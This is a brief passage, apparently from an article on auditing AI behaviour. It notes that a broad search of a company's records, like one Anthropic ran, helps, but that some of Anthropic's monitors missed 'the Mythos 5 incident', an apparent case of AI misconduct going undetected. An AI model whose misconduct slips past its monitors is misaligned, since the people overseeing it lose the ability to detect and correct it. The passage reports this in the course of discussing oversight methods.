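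A much broader search of a company's records, like the one Anthropic ran, avoids much of this problem. But misconduct in the records can still go unrecognized, and some of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident.
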